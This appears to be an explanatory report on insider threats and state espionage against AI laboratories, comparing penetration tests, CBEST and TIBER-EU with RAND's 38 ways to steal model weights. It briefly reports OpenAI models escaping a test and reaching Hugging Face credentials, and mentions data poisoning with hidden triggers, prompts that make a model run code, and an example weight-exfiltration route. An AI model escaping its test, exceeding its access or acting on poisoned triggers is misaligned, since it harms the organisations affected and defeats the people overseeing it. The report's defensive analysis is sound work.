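# Insider threats and state espionage against AI laboratories, and how they differ from ordinary penetration testing

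## What penetration tests check and what AI laboratories need to protect

AI laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are organisations that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Training is expensive and produces files and know-how that competitors, criminals and foreign governments have reason to want. Like banks and software companies, laboratories commission penetration tests, in which specialists attack their systems with permission and report the weaknesses they find. Besides attacking systems, a foreign intelligence service can pay or pressure an employee, get one of its own people hired, tamper with software or hardware before the laboratory receives it, or send officers to a building. Most commercial testers have neither the permission nor the budget to imitate these methods.

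### How a penetration test works

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) defines penetration testing as testing in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. It divides the standard procedure into planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

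During planning, the client and the testers agree on the scope, meaning the systems the testers may attack. They also write the rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may do, when, and how. Management approves the plan in writing before any testing begins. In the next phase, called discovery or reconnaissance, the testers collect information about the target, such as its internet addresses, staff names and software, and check databases for known flaws in that software.

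Then the testers attack. A scanner can only show that a flaw may exist, whereas a successful attack (an "exploitation") confirms it. A first success seldom gives the testers full control. More often it shows them a part of the network that outsiders cannot see, so they return to discovery to look for the next step. They keep logs throughout, and at the end they give the client a report with the weaknesses, a risk rating and advice on repairs, which the client is responsible for making. Scarfone and colleagues advise clients to look for root causes too, because a bad procedure can cause a technical weakness.

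This method is suited to finding faults in software or its configuration. Scarfone and colleagues list eight categories that cover most of the weaknesses testers exploit, and all eight are faults of this kind. They include insecure settings, programs that fail to check user input, and file permissions that give too many people access. An employee can copy files they are allowed to open for their job without exploiting any of these weaknesses.

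Testers also work under limits that real attackers ignore. A test often has a narrow scope because time is short, while an attacker can take as long as necessary. Clients tend not to allow techniques that might crash a working system, and some allow certain tools only on certain days.

A penetration test can also begin inside the network. In an assumed-breach test, the client gives the testers the access of an ordinary employee, or sometimes of an administrator, and the testers see how much further they can get. This shows fairly well what damage a dishonest employee could do through the network, or an outsider with an employee's password. It does not show how hard it would be to find a willing employee, or whether that person's colleagues would notice anything. Some testers also call a help desk under a false name or try to get past a locked door. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge such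 methods but leave the details out of their guide.

In an ordinary penetration test, the client wants as full a list of faults as possible, and IT staff usually know about the attack. A red team instead receives a goal, such as reaching a protected file, and needs only one way to get there. Senior managers know about the exercise but the defenders usually do not, so the client also learns whether anyone notices. Scarfone and colleagues call this approach covert testing. They say it is slow and expensive, because the testers have to stay hidden, and misses many weaknesses, because the testers normally take the easiest route. If a client wants to imitate a specific enemy, the testers also need intelligence about how that enemy works. This is called a threat-led test, and financial authorities in Britain and the EU run the best-known schemes, CBEST and TIBER-EU.

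AI laboratories still lack a common specification for exercises of this kind. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank possible work on AI security. Writing specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second for cost-effectiveness, behind a shared hub of security resources. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to laboratories, and the paper discloses that the recommendation could bring Irregular business. The ranking came from the wider group of experts, though Irregular's staff helped to design the interviews and the workshop.

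### Kinds of insider

An insider is anyone, including a contractor, with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information. The term does not imply bad intent.

A careless insider gives away information by accident, for instance by talking too freely at a conference. A self-interested insider takes material for private reasons, such as money, a grievance or a head start at a new employer. A recruited insider is an existing employee whom an outside party persuades, pays or coerces to help. A placed insider takes the job to serve an outside party. A person can move between categories. For example, an employee who copies files out of resentment may later find a foreign buyer.

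Different kinds of insider call for different defences. A background check has some chance of catching a placed insider, who already has something to hide when interviewed. It is of little use against a recruited insider, who may have been honest when hired and fallen into debt three years later. Software that flags unusual copying may catch a self-interested employee who takes thousands of files, but it cannot detect what someone says over dinner.

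RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, gathered the views of 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025 on how attackers might obtain a laboratory's technical know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants consistently put human intelligence, meaning the collection of information through people, at the top of their concerns. RAND lists bribes, extortion, seduction and the placement of job candidates among the methods. The experts worried just as much about employees who let something slip in casual conversation.

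### What a laboratory holds

The obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND's earlier study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), focused on them because they contain in one file the result of all the money, data and research that went into training. The study cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure of the network, which may be possible to infer from the weights. The developer's restrictions and monitoring no longer apply to the stolen copy.

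The size of model weights helps the defender. The largest models take up terabytes, and moving that much data out of a data centre takes time and leaves traces. Laboratories can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. But Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief can compress weights before moving them, so size protects them less than it seems to.

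Algorithmic insights take up far less space. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define them as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit in a sentence or two. The central idea of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is short enough that someone could have revealed it at a party or in an overheard phone call. Such insights can be valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief can reuse an insight in each new model, whereas stolen weights go out of date. But an insight is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, while weights are useful at once.

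Source code falls between the two. Nobody could memorise a complete training program, but it fits on a small storage device, and many developers have copies on their machines. Plans, such as research priorities and release dates, appear in slides, messages and meetings, where anyone who can see a screen or hear a conversation can learn them.

Laboratories also need to protect the integrity of training, meaning that a model comes out as its developers intended. An attacker who alters the training data or code can do harm without stealing anything. The model may turn out weaker, or behave normally until it meets a trigger the attacker has chosen. Gekker and colleagues name sabotage and data poisoning alongside theft as dangers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a case that combines poisoning and theft, in which poisoned training data causes a finished model to release a laboratory's insights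 on cue. Both RAND studies otherwise concentrate on theft, so meeting one of RAND's security levels shows little about a laboratory's resistance to sabotage.

### RAND's scales of attack and defence

In 2024, RAND drew up two matching scales for comparing defences with attackers. Attackers are rated by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and a system at a given security level, from SL1 to SL5, should withstand attackers at the same-numbered OC level.

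| Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely stop most such efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with much less money and skill but significant access | SL3: can likely stop crime syndicates or insiders |
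| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4: can likely stop most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

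RAND estimates that the leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations they care about most.

RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, though RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 covers both insiders, such as disgruntled researchers, and crime syndicates. RAND groups them because robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap.

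The insider in OC3 acts with few resources. RAND counts human intelligence and physical operations among the skills of OC4 and OC5 attackers, so an employee whom a state has recruited or placed belongs in those higher categories. A laboratory at SL3 could reasonably claim to withstand a resentful engineer, but not the same engineer with equipment, money and instructions from an intelligence service.

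RAND expects more rigorous testing at higher security levels (SLs). External reviews become mandatory at SL2. At SL3, a laboratory should use an elite outside team whose tests also cover insider threats, and should separately test physical access to its buildings. At SL4, the testers need experience with intelligence agencies.

The scales rest largely on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, who also helped it assess 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels, so that part of the table deserves less confidence. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims to keep open the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029.

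### What attackers are known to have taken

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it noted reports of other breaches. No later confirmed case appears to have become public by early December 2026.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked for good. It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023, when Meta was sharing it with approved researchers. It also cited a model that the French company Mistral had given to early customers, whose leak the company's head confirmed in January 2024. Leaks like these are easy to notice because anyone can download the file, whereas a spy who copied the weights would have every reason to keep quiet.

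In 2023, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, someone broke into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of its technology. The thief is not thought to have reached training data or algorithms. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, and the New York Times reported the breach the following year. In July 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*, models that OpenAI was testing reached internal data and credentials at the AI company Hugging Face, with no insider or state involved.

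American officials also call it "stealing" when Chinese companies practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The newsletter Transformer reported such remarks from the US treasury secretary and the White House science adviser in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities but not its weights, and it requires access only to the model's answers.

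The absence of a confirmed theft should probably give a laboratory little comfort. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

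## The most demanding authorised tests: CBEST and TIBER-EU

In Britain and the EU, large banks regularly hire people to attack their live systems for about three months, with a regulator watching. These are probably the most demanding authorised tests with published rules, so they show roughly how closely a lawful test can imitate a foreign intelligence service. Governments may run harder tests on their own agencies and keep the rules secret.

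British regulators have used CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the guide for participating institutions. A bank undergoes CBEST when the regulator asks, sometimes after an incident, or when the bank volunteers and the regulator agrees. The European counterpart is TIBER-EU. The European Central Bank (ECB) hosts the centre that coordinates it, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out a common method that national authorities can choose to adopt.

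The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on how financial firms withstand computer failures and attacks, now requires the most important institutions to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years, as the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which follow TIBER-EU closely. They apply, among others, to the largest banks and to payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, unless the authority decides that a test is not justified.

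### Who takes part and who knows

An EU test involves five groups. The bank's control team manages the test. An outside company, the threat intelligence provider, studies who might attack the bank and how. The testers, or red team, carry out the attack, and test managers from the public authority supervise. The bank's remaining staff, and sometimes its suppliers' employees, form the blue team, which defends the bank without knowing that a test is under way. CBEST has almost the same arrangement under slightly different names.

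Only the control team, the bank's top management, the two hired companies and the authority know about the test, and they refer to it by a code name. The European Commission says the test is kept secret because security staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual, so the bank would perform better than it would in a real attack. The Bank of England also has each bank's intelligence staff assessed, but only after the attack is over, because the questions might reveal the test.

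Because the test is kept secret from the defenders, they may want to call the police if they notice something. Control teams therefore include people at the top of the bank's incident-reporting chain, who can stop the call without explaining why to everyone below them.

A bank also has some incentive to make its test results look good. Under CBEST, the hired companies must tell the regulator if they suspect the bank of warning its security staff, leaving weak systems out of the test or pressing for a more favourable report. In TIBER-EU, the test manager can refuse to recognise a test if there has been foul play. An AI laboratory could use the TIBER-EU method, which the ECB offers to firms in any sector, but it would need an outsider with similar powers.

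### From intelligence to an attack

The bank first lists its critical functions and the computer systems that support them. A function is critical if its failure would seriously harm the bank or its customers. For each system in the test, the control team sets the testers at least one goal, called a flag, such as reading protected data or gaining the ability to change it. In CBEST, the regulator proposes the services and agrees the goals with the bank.

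The threat intelligence provider then looks at the bank as an attacker would. It searches for leaked passwords, web addresses that could be mistaken for the bank's, revealing social media posts by employees, and sometimes ways into the building. It also profiles likely attackers, including their motives and usual methods. The provider uses both sets of information to write scenarios, each describing an attacker, the attacker's goal and a complete route to it.

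The head of the control team selects at least three scenarios. Under the EU rules, these must include an attack on the availability of a service, one on the integrity of data and one on confidentiality. One of the three may be based on a possible future threat instead of known attackers. The provider bases the others on what real attackers have done. The Bank of England asks for scenarios that are probable rather than theoretically possible.

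This preference is a drawback for anyone worried about a rare, very capable attacker. Methods not yet seen in public will seldom appear in the evidence, and the single imagined scenario can cover only a few of them.

Finally, the testers turn the scenarios into a plan that lists the steps, timing, permitted and forbidden techniques, and any help they expect to need. The control team and the authority must approve the plan, but the testers can look for another route if they meet an obstacle, as a real attacker would.

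### How long it takes and how it ends

| Phase | CBEST | TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, including scope and contracts | About 6 weeks | Up to 6 months |
| Threat intelligence | About 10 weeks | About 4 to 6 weeks |
| Attack | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | About 2 to 3 weeks of planning, then at least 12 weeks of attack |
| Closure | About 4 weeks | About 18 weeks, or more if the authority needs time to assess the reports |

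The CBEST figures are estimates, and the Bank of England finds that a whole CBEST project takes 9 to 12 months on average. A TIBER-EU test that takes all the time allowed for preparation and closure lasts more than a year.

When the attack ends, the head of the control team tells the blue team that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to report what they did. The blue team then writes its own account, matching each step of the attack with whatever it noticed at the time. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the two teams go through it together in what the ECB calls a replay. They also hold a "purple teaming" exercise to explore what the test left open, such as a route the testers had no time to try.

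The bank then sends the authority a summary and a plan for repairs. Neither scheme has a pass mark. The EU authority signs an attestation that the test followed the rules, and a bank can receive one even if the testers reached every flag. In CBEST, the testers also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources, and the regulator monitors the repairs for six to twelve months, or longer.

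### Forbidden means

TIBER-EU has the most explicit list of forbidden methods. The ECB tells banks to name prohibited activities in their contracts with testers and intelligence providers. Most of these concern damage, unauthorised targets and leaks of the results, but the list ends with "blackmail; threatening or bribing employees". The list is not exhaustive, and the ECB also prohibits illegal and unethical actions in general. RAND lists bribery and extortion among the ways to obtain a laboratory's know-how through its staff, so TIBER-EU testers are not allowed to try some of the methods that laboratories need to defend against.

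The binding EU rules are less explicit. The European Commission's regulation bans five activities, which correspond to the first five on the TIBER-EU list, but it omits bribery, threats and blackmail without explaining why. The omission does not permit testers to bribe people, because they must respect legal and ethical limits throughout, and every test plan must state which techniques are allowed, "including ethical boundaries for social engineering" (the manipulation of people). An authority seems very unlikely to approve blackmail, but the people who write and approve each plan decide the exact boundary.

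The Bank of England's CBEST guide does not mention bribery or blackmail, but it notes that some scenarios "cannot be taken forward for ethical or legal reasons". It supplies separate legal clauses for the contracts. Testing companies must belong to CREST, an industry body with an enforceable code of conduct.

Testers need permission to attack a supplier. Both EU lists forbid the "unauthorised inclusion of out-of-scope systems", and the European Commission also forbids unauthorised destruction of equipment belonging to the bank or its suppliers. In Britain, testers who attack systems without permission may break the Computer Misuse Act. Banks can arrange permission in advance, and the ECB recommends contracts that allow testing on a supplier's infrastructure. A few of the supplier's managers can then join the control team without their colleagues knowing about the test. But a real attacker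 can choose a supplier that hasn't agreed to any testing, such as the maker of a small program that the bank installed years ago.

TIBER-EU allows testers to get past physical security to reach the network or plant a device, provided the bank formally consents and they stay within the law. The Bank of England, however, gives physical attacks as an example of a scenario that may fall outside a CBEST test. Even with a client's consent, testers can be arrested, as two were in Iowa.

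One activity in TIBER-EU comes close to using a placed insider. The ECB mentions the "deployment of people into the entity under various guises to gather intelligence" among the things that need legal review. A tester who took a job at the bank would fit this description, but the intelligence phase lasts only about six weeks, which is shorter than many hiring processes, so a tester posing as a visitor or contractor seems more likely. The phase is also too short to imitate an agent who works quietly for two years before copying anything.

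### Legal, ethical and budgetary limits

Testers hold back for several reasons, only some of which a client can change. Legal limits are the firmest. A bank can permit an attack on its own computers, but it cannot consent on behalf of an employee to being blackmailed, or on behalf of another company to a break-in.

A fake bribe is a less obvious case, because the employer could agree to it, no secrets would have to leave the building, and it might be legal in some countries. But the tester would be tempting an employee, without their consent, to do something that could end their career, and colleagues who heard about it might trust their employer less. Asking all staff in advance to consent to such tests would remove much of the ethical objection, but it would also make them suspicious of any offer, so the test would no longer show how they behave when they suspect nothing.

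Testing budgets could in principle grow, but no plausible increase in an ordinary budget would match an OC4 operation. The European Commission requires a team of external testers to have at least three members, including a manager with five years' experience and two others with at least two years each. Three people working for the minimum of 12 weeks put in 36 weeks of work, while an OC4 operation on RAND's scale, with 100 people for a year, takes about 5,200. The comparison is rough, because real red teams may be larger than the minimum and not all of a state's people work on the final attack. A well-funded test could come much closer to an OC3 operation, which involves ten professionals working for several months.

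The ECB says that TIBER-EU tests normally take place every three years because of the resources and expense involved.

These tests are also limited because they run on live systems. Under CBEST, testers can reach a point from which they could launch a destructive attack, but they must stop before doing damage. This restricts tests of sabotage more than tests of theft, because testers can show that theft is possible by copying a harmless decoy file. A laboratory would be very unlikely to let testers corrupt the training of its next model to see whether anyone noticed, although it could let them try on a small copy.

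### The testers' reply

Testers can address part of this problem by having the client give them whatever they would have gained by bribing an employee.

Testers may receive information about the bank's people, procedures and systems before the attack starts. The ECB allows this if an advanced attacker could have found out the same things with more time and fewer ethical limits. If the testers get stuck during the attack because time is short or the bank has defended itself well, the control team may give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, so that they can test the next layer of defence. The control team should not give them the flag or switch off security controls. CBEST has a similar procedure called "de-chaining", and in both schemes the testers record the help they received.

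If an employee catches the testers beyond doubt and the test cannot otherwise continue, the EU rules allow a limited joint exercise with the defenders. In "catch-and-release", the defenders let the testers carry on after detecting them. The two sides can also practise decisions in a war game or try out a particular security measure together. This gives some information about later stages of the attack, though the defenders are no longer taken by surprise.

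CBEST also has scenarios with a simulated malicious employee, which are a form of assumed breach. The Bank of England wants every bank to discuss these, along with attacks through a supplier. The simulated insider can act alone or for a sponsor, possibly a state. The testers and the control team decide the insider's type of account, privileges and knowledge of the business. They should consider involving real staff, with real user profiles and live devices, because a newly created account might attract attention. RAND also wants tests at SL3 to cover insider threats.

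This reply seems strong for designing defences inside the network. A laboratory can assume that one of its employees will eventually agree to help a foreign intelligence service, and work out what that person could take. It does not need to know how likely this is to decide that no engineer acting alone should be able to copy the model weights.

However, tests that start from this assumption leave out every defence that works before an attacker has access. Background checks might have kept a placed insider out, and an employee who trusts the security team might report a strange offer the same day. A laboratory that always starts its tests with a working account will not learn whether these defences work or whether to spend more on them.

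### An example with an employee's account

Suppose that a laboratory borrows the CBEST method. Its control team puts a decoy file next to the weights of its newest model and asks the testers to copy it. A research engineer who knows about the test lends them a work account and laptop. The attack might go as follows:

- On days 1 to 3, the testers read whatever the account can open without breaking a rule, including design documents for the next model.
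- On day 4, they find a colleague's password in a shared spreadsheet.
- On day 9, they use the password to enter the system that stores the weights, and find the decoy.
- On day 10, they start copying it in small pieces.
- On day 16, monitoring software reports unusual traffic.
- On day 17, the security team blocks both accounts. By then, three quarters of the file has gone.

The laboratory learns from this that the testers could open the design documents directly from the account and reach the decoy with one stolen password. It detected them seven days after they first used that password and took another day to respond. It also learns how much of a large file an attacker could remove in that time, and that it should search its shared files for passwords.

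As in any assumed-breach test, the laboratory does not learn whether the engineer would have accepted an offer, and at what price, or would have reported the approach.

The test can overstate an insider's reach, because professional testers may break into more systems than an ordinary engineer could. But it can also overstate the chance of detecting an insider. An engineer knows where everything is and has a normal reason to be there, while a stranger using the same account will search in unfamiliar places, so monitoring software may catch the testers sooner.

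The first three days are perhaps the most worrying. The testers triggered no alarm because the account had permission to read the documents. An insider who wanted algorithmic insights rather than weights could remember the main ideas from them, without needing the colleague's password.

### Published results

Both schemes treat the results of individual tests as highly sensitive, but British regulators publish an anonymised summary. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), last updated on 20 January 2026, covers 13 assessments carried out in 2025 and reports 469 successful tactics, about 36 per assessment.

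This is not a success rate. The summary has no figures for how many tactics failed, how often testers reached their flags, or how long they went unnoticed. Some of the tactics were probably minor, since the Bank of England's list of attack stages begins with collecting employees' names and email addresses from public sources. Even a percentage of flags reached would be hard to interpret without knowing how much help the testers received.

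The weaknesses that let testers succeed are more informative than the successes themselves, and many are basic. Some institutions had unpatched systems or weak passwords, and some employees kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders. Help desks sometimes helped people without properly checking who they were. Access rights were often too broad, and networks lacked internal barriers, so testers who got in could move around. Some monitoring systems were too poorly tuned to detect an attack early or to notice data leaving. These institutions belong to a heavily regulated industry, and the scheme had existed for over ten years, so it would be a little surprising if young, fast-growing AI companies did much better, though results from banks can't establish this.

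Testers most often imitated state actors, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, the manipulation of staff, or a malicious insider. The Bank of England counts people who turn malicious under coercion as insiders. Testers presumably imitated such a person without coercing anyone, by starting with the access that coercion would have given them, as in the example above.

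In Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, an industry commentator objects that CBEST tests are "limited point in time assessments" and should supplement a firm's internal testing. The ECB similarly describes TIBER-EU tests as snapshots. This is a particular weakness against insider threats, because in the three years between two tests a laboratory may hire most of its staff, and an employee who was loyal during the first test may receive an offer to spy well before the second.

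## RAND's list of 38 ways to steal a model

To learn what its tests leave out, an AI laboratory needs a list of everything a thief might try, including methods no tester would use. The usual starting point is RAND's 2024 study of model weights, by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. It describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights or get closer to them, and estimates how likely different attackers are to succeed with each.

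The goal of the draft SL5 standard comes from the top level of the RAND study's defence scale. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the study's list to cover algorithmic insights.

### How RAND built the list

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked for leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies. The rest were six government information security specialists, six people from the security industry, and two experts on insider threats. The interviewers asked, among other things, which attacks laboratories underestimate and whether there were public examples of those attacks.

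A method went on the list if RAND found evidence that someone had used it successfully. Without such evidence, it could still qualify if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work, or if several knew of real cases that had never been made public.

Most of the precedents come from outside AI. For bribery and persuasion, RAND cites Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited because of her views on American policy in Central America and who spied inside US intelligence for well over a decade. For placed candidates, it cites Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviet Union. The supply-chain examples include the theft of financial data on 110 million customers of Target, the American retailer, by attackers who got into its network through the heating and cooling system. In a physical attack on a Japanese bank in London, people posing as night cleaners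 attached keystroke recorders to the bank's computers.

These cases show that a method can work, but they are little help in estimating how often it does, because nobody keeps a public count of employees who turned down a bribe. A few cases fit their category loosely. RAND lists Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola, under candidate placement. She went to prison for stealing trade secrets, but that does not show that anyone had placed her at the company.

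### What the scores mean

The experts helped score each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A 1 means a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. RAND assumes the target is an average technology company with only SL1 security. If a method is meant to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes the company has that defence too.

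An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. Running malicious code on an employee's computer would not count if that computer had no useful access. The score also reflects whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, and it applies to the most capable attackers in each class.

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on draft scores they thought were wrong, so a given score may reflect only a few opinions. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND also disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attackers could not do something it had already done. That seems reasonable, but it may make the scores a little too high, because it mainly excludes opinions that underestimate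 attackers. Even years without a known case cannot refute a claim that a method is easy, since successful spies stay hidden.

They are also two and a half years old, since RAND announced the study on 30 May 2024 in its newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure*. RAND marked seven methods as liable to change very quickly: manipulation of staff, password cracking and all five methods specific to AI.

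### What an ordinary test covers

Four of the nine categories cover ordinary digital security and contain 15 of the 38 ways. Another five ways apply only to AI systems. The remaining 18 involve unusual access to data or networks, physical access, suppliers, or people.

The table below lists all 38, using RAND's categories. The sorting into columns is this report's judgement about an ordinary commercial penetration test, guided by the methods and limits that Scarfone and colleagues describe. Several entries could change columns under an unusual contract.

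| Category | Usually covered | Partly covered | Usually omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Flaws with a repair that the target has not installed; reported flaws without a full repair | Newly found flaws | A large stock of secret flaws |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Cracking passwords; using exposed passwords; widening access already gained | Manipulating staff | |
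| Undermining the access control system (4) | | Weak encryption or authentication; faults in the system's code | Deliberate backdoors; stealing a secret on which a whole protocol depends |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Wrong settings; neglected alternative ways to log in | Forgotten copies of sensitive data | |
| Attacks specific to AI (5) | | Faults in machine-learning software; prompts that make a model run code | Tampering with machine-learning components; working out weights from a model's answers (extraction); distillation |
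| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | | | Reaching computers kept off the internet; side channels; eavesdropping |
| Physical access (7) | | Entering a building; leaving infected devices for staff to find; defeating electronic locks and cameras | Access to devices elsewhere; breaking into protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain (3) | | | Services and equipment; outside code; suppliers that hold information |
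| Human intelligence (5) | | | Bribes and cooperation; extortion; placing a candidate; pressure on the organisation; access agreed with its leaders |

A backdoor is a hidden way in that someone has built into a product. A side channel is a physical trace of a computer's work, such as its sound or power use, that lets an attacker infer what the computer is processing. The CIA once placed microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up the sounds of a cipher machine.

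By this count, an ordinary penetration test covers 7 of the 38 ways to steal a model, all of them digital. It partly covers another 10 and omits 21. Of the 18 ways in the last four categories, it partly covers three, usually only if the client also asks for a physical test.

The classification of some entries is debatable. Testers often send staff fake emails, for example, but they don't spend six months befriending an engineer, so manipulation of staff counts as partly covered. They also check outside code for known flaws, which is different from looking for something an attacker has deliberately hidden in it. Reclassifying a few of these entries would change the totals but wouldn't change the general picture much.

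RAND scores 18 of the 38 ways at 4 or 5 for an OC4 attacker, meaning it gives a standard operation by a leading state at least a 60% chance of success with each. An ordinary penetration test covers four of these 18, partly covers six and omits eight. The omitted eight are exploiting a stock of secret flaws, tampering with machine-learning components, eavesdropping, accessing devices away from the office, compromising services or equipment, compromising outside code, bribery, and extortion.

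### Bribery, placed candidates and suppliers

The scores for attacks through people and suppliers rise steeply with the attacker's strength. The last row of the table shows an ordinary digital attack for comparison.

| Way | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
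| Services and equipment the target uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code in the target's software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers that hold information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Machine-learning components | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws with a repair not yet installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The score for bribery rises from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3, which means a lone professional will probably fail but a crime syndicate will probably succeed. A laboratory therefore has reason to plan for bribery even if no foreign state is interested in it. Bribes may not explain the whole increase, because the score also covers "cooperation", which includes help from employees who already have a grievance or a cause.

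The low scores for extortion are a little odd. RAND writes that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten them, yet OC1 and OC2 attackers score 1. Perhaps the experts thought that such a threat would rarely help an amateur steal the weights.

Placing a candidate is slower and more expensive than recruiting someone who already works for the laboratory, since the attacker has to train a person and get them hired. But RAND points out that many organisations choose staff by similar criteria, so an agent whom a state trained years earlier for another purpose may suit an AI laboratory with small adjustments. This helps explain why the rating for placement rises from 1 for a crime syndicate to 5 for the most capable states.

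Recruiting an existing employee may also be easier than it sounds, because the spy can lie about who they are and what they want. An engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear from a supposed campaigner with a plan to slow it down, and another might be paid to try out a new product. Employees who don't know they are helping a foreign state have less reason to refuse or to tell the security team. RAND argues that people without experience of human intelligence operations instead picture a spy who must persuade a loyal employee to betray an employer.

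For lone professional hackers (OC2), RAND's scores average 2.0 across the 15 digital ways and 1.2 across the 18 ways that involve unusual access, premises, suppliers or people. For the most capable states (OC5), the averages are 4.2 and 4.3. A laboratory worried about OC2 attackers can reasonably spend most of its testing budget on digital attacks, but the scores don't justify favouring them when the concern is OC5.

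### Why the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about the four digital categories but disagreed widely about unusual access, physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. They also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 attackers than about weaker ones. The scores that matter most for state espionage are therefore the least certain.

RAND observes that the disputed methods lie outside ordinary cybersecurity, receive little academic study, or are limited to a small group of attackers. Public databases recorded almost 30,000 critical software flaws in the decade before the study, and testers regularly find more. But intelligence agencies hold most of the evidence about bribery and tampered hardware, and they rarely publish it. Some of the disagreement probably comes from this unequal access to information, since a government specialist who has seen secret cases may give a different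 answer from a company engineer who has not, even if both reason well.

For the AI-specific methods, by contrast, most experts agreed that nobody could be sure. Opinions on extracting a model's weights from its answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

The experts agreed more about insiders. They generally considered them a significant risk that deserved significant effort, even though they disagreed about the human intelligence scores. Two people can both believe that a dishonest engineer could do enormous damage while disagreeing about whether bribes work a third of the time or nearly always. Insiders can also use methods from other categories, such as copying data from a badly configured system.

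It is hard to tell whether the uncertain scores are too low or too high. RAND thinks they may well be too low, because states use methods unknown to outside experts and a state that has already built its tools pays little for one more operation. But the hypothetical victim has only SL1 security, and a leading laboratory presumably has better, which could make the scores too high.

But better security lowers some scores more than others. Prompt software updates and strong passwords make many digital attacks harder but do almost nothing to make an employee refuse a bribe. They help against bribery only indirectly, if the laboratory also restricts what each employee can access. A laboratory with good conventional security should therefore discount the digital scores more than the human ones.

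### Ways open only to the strongest attackers

RAND reports that eight of the 38 ways score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. Its score table actually contains nine:

- deliberate backdoors in the access control system
- extracting weights from a model's answers
- side channels
- defeating electronic locks and cameras
- breaking into protected hardware
- an armed break-in
- a military takeover
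- placing a candidate
- pressure on the organisation, for example by an investor who promotes a partnership that gives an outsider access.

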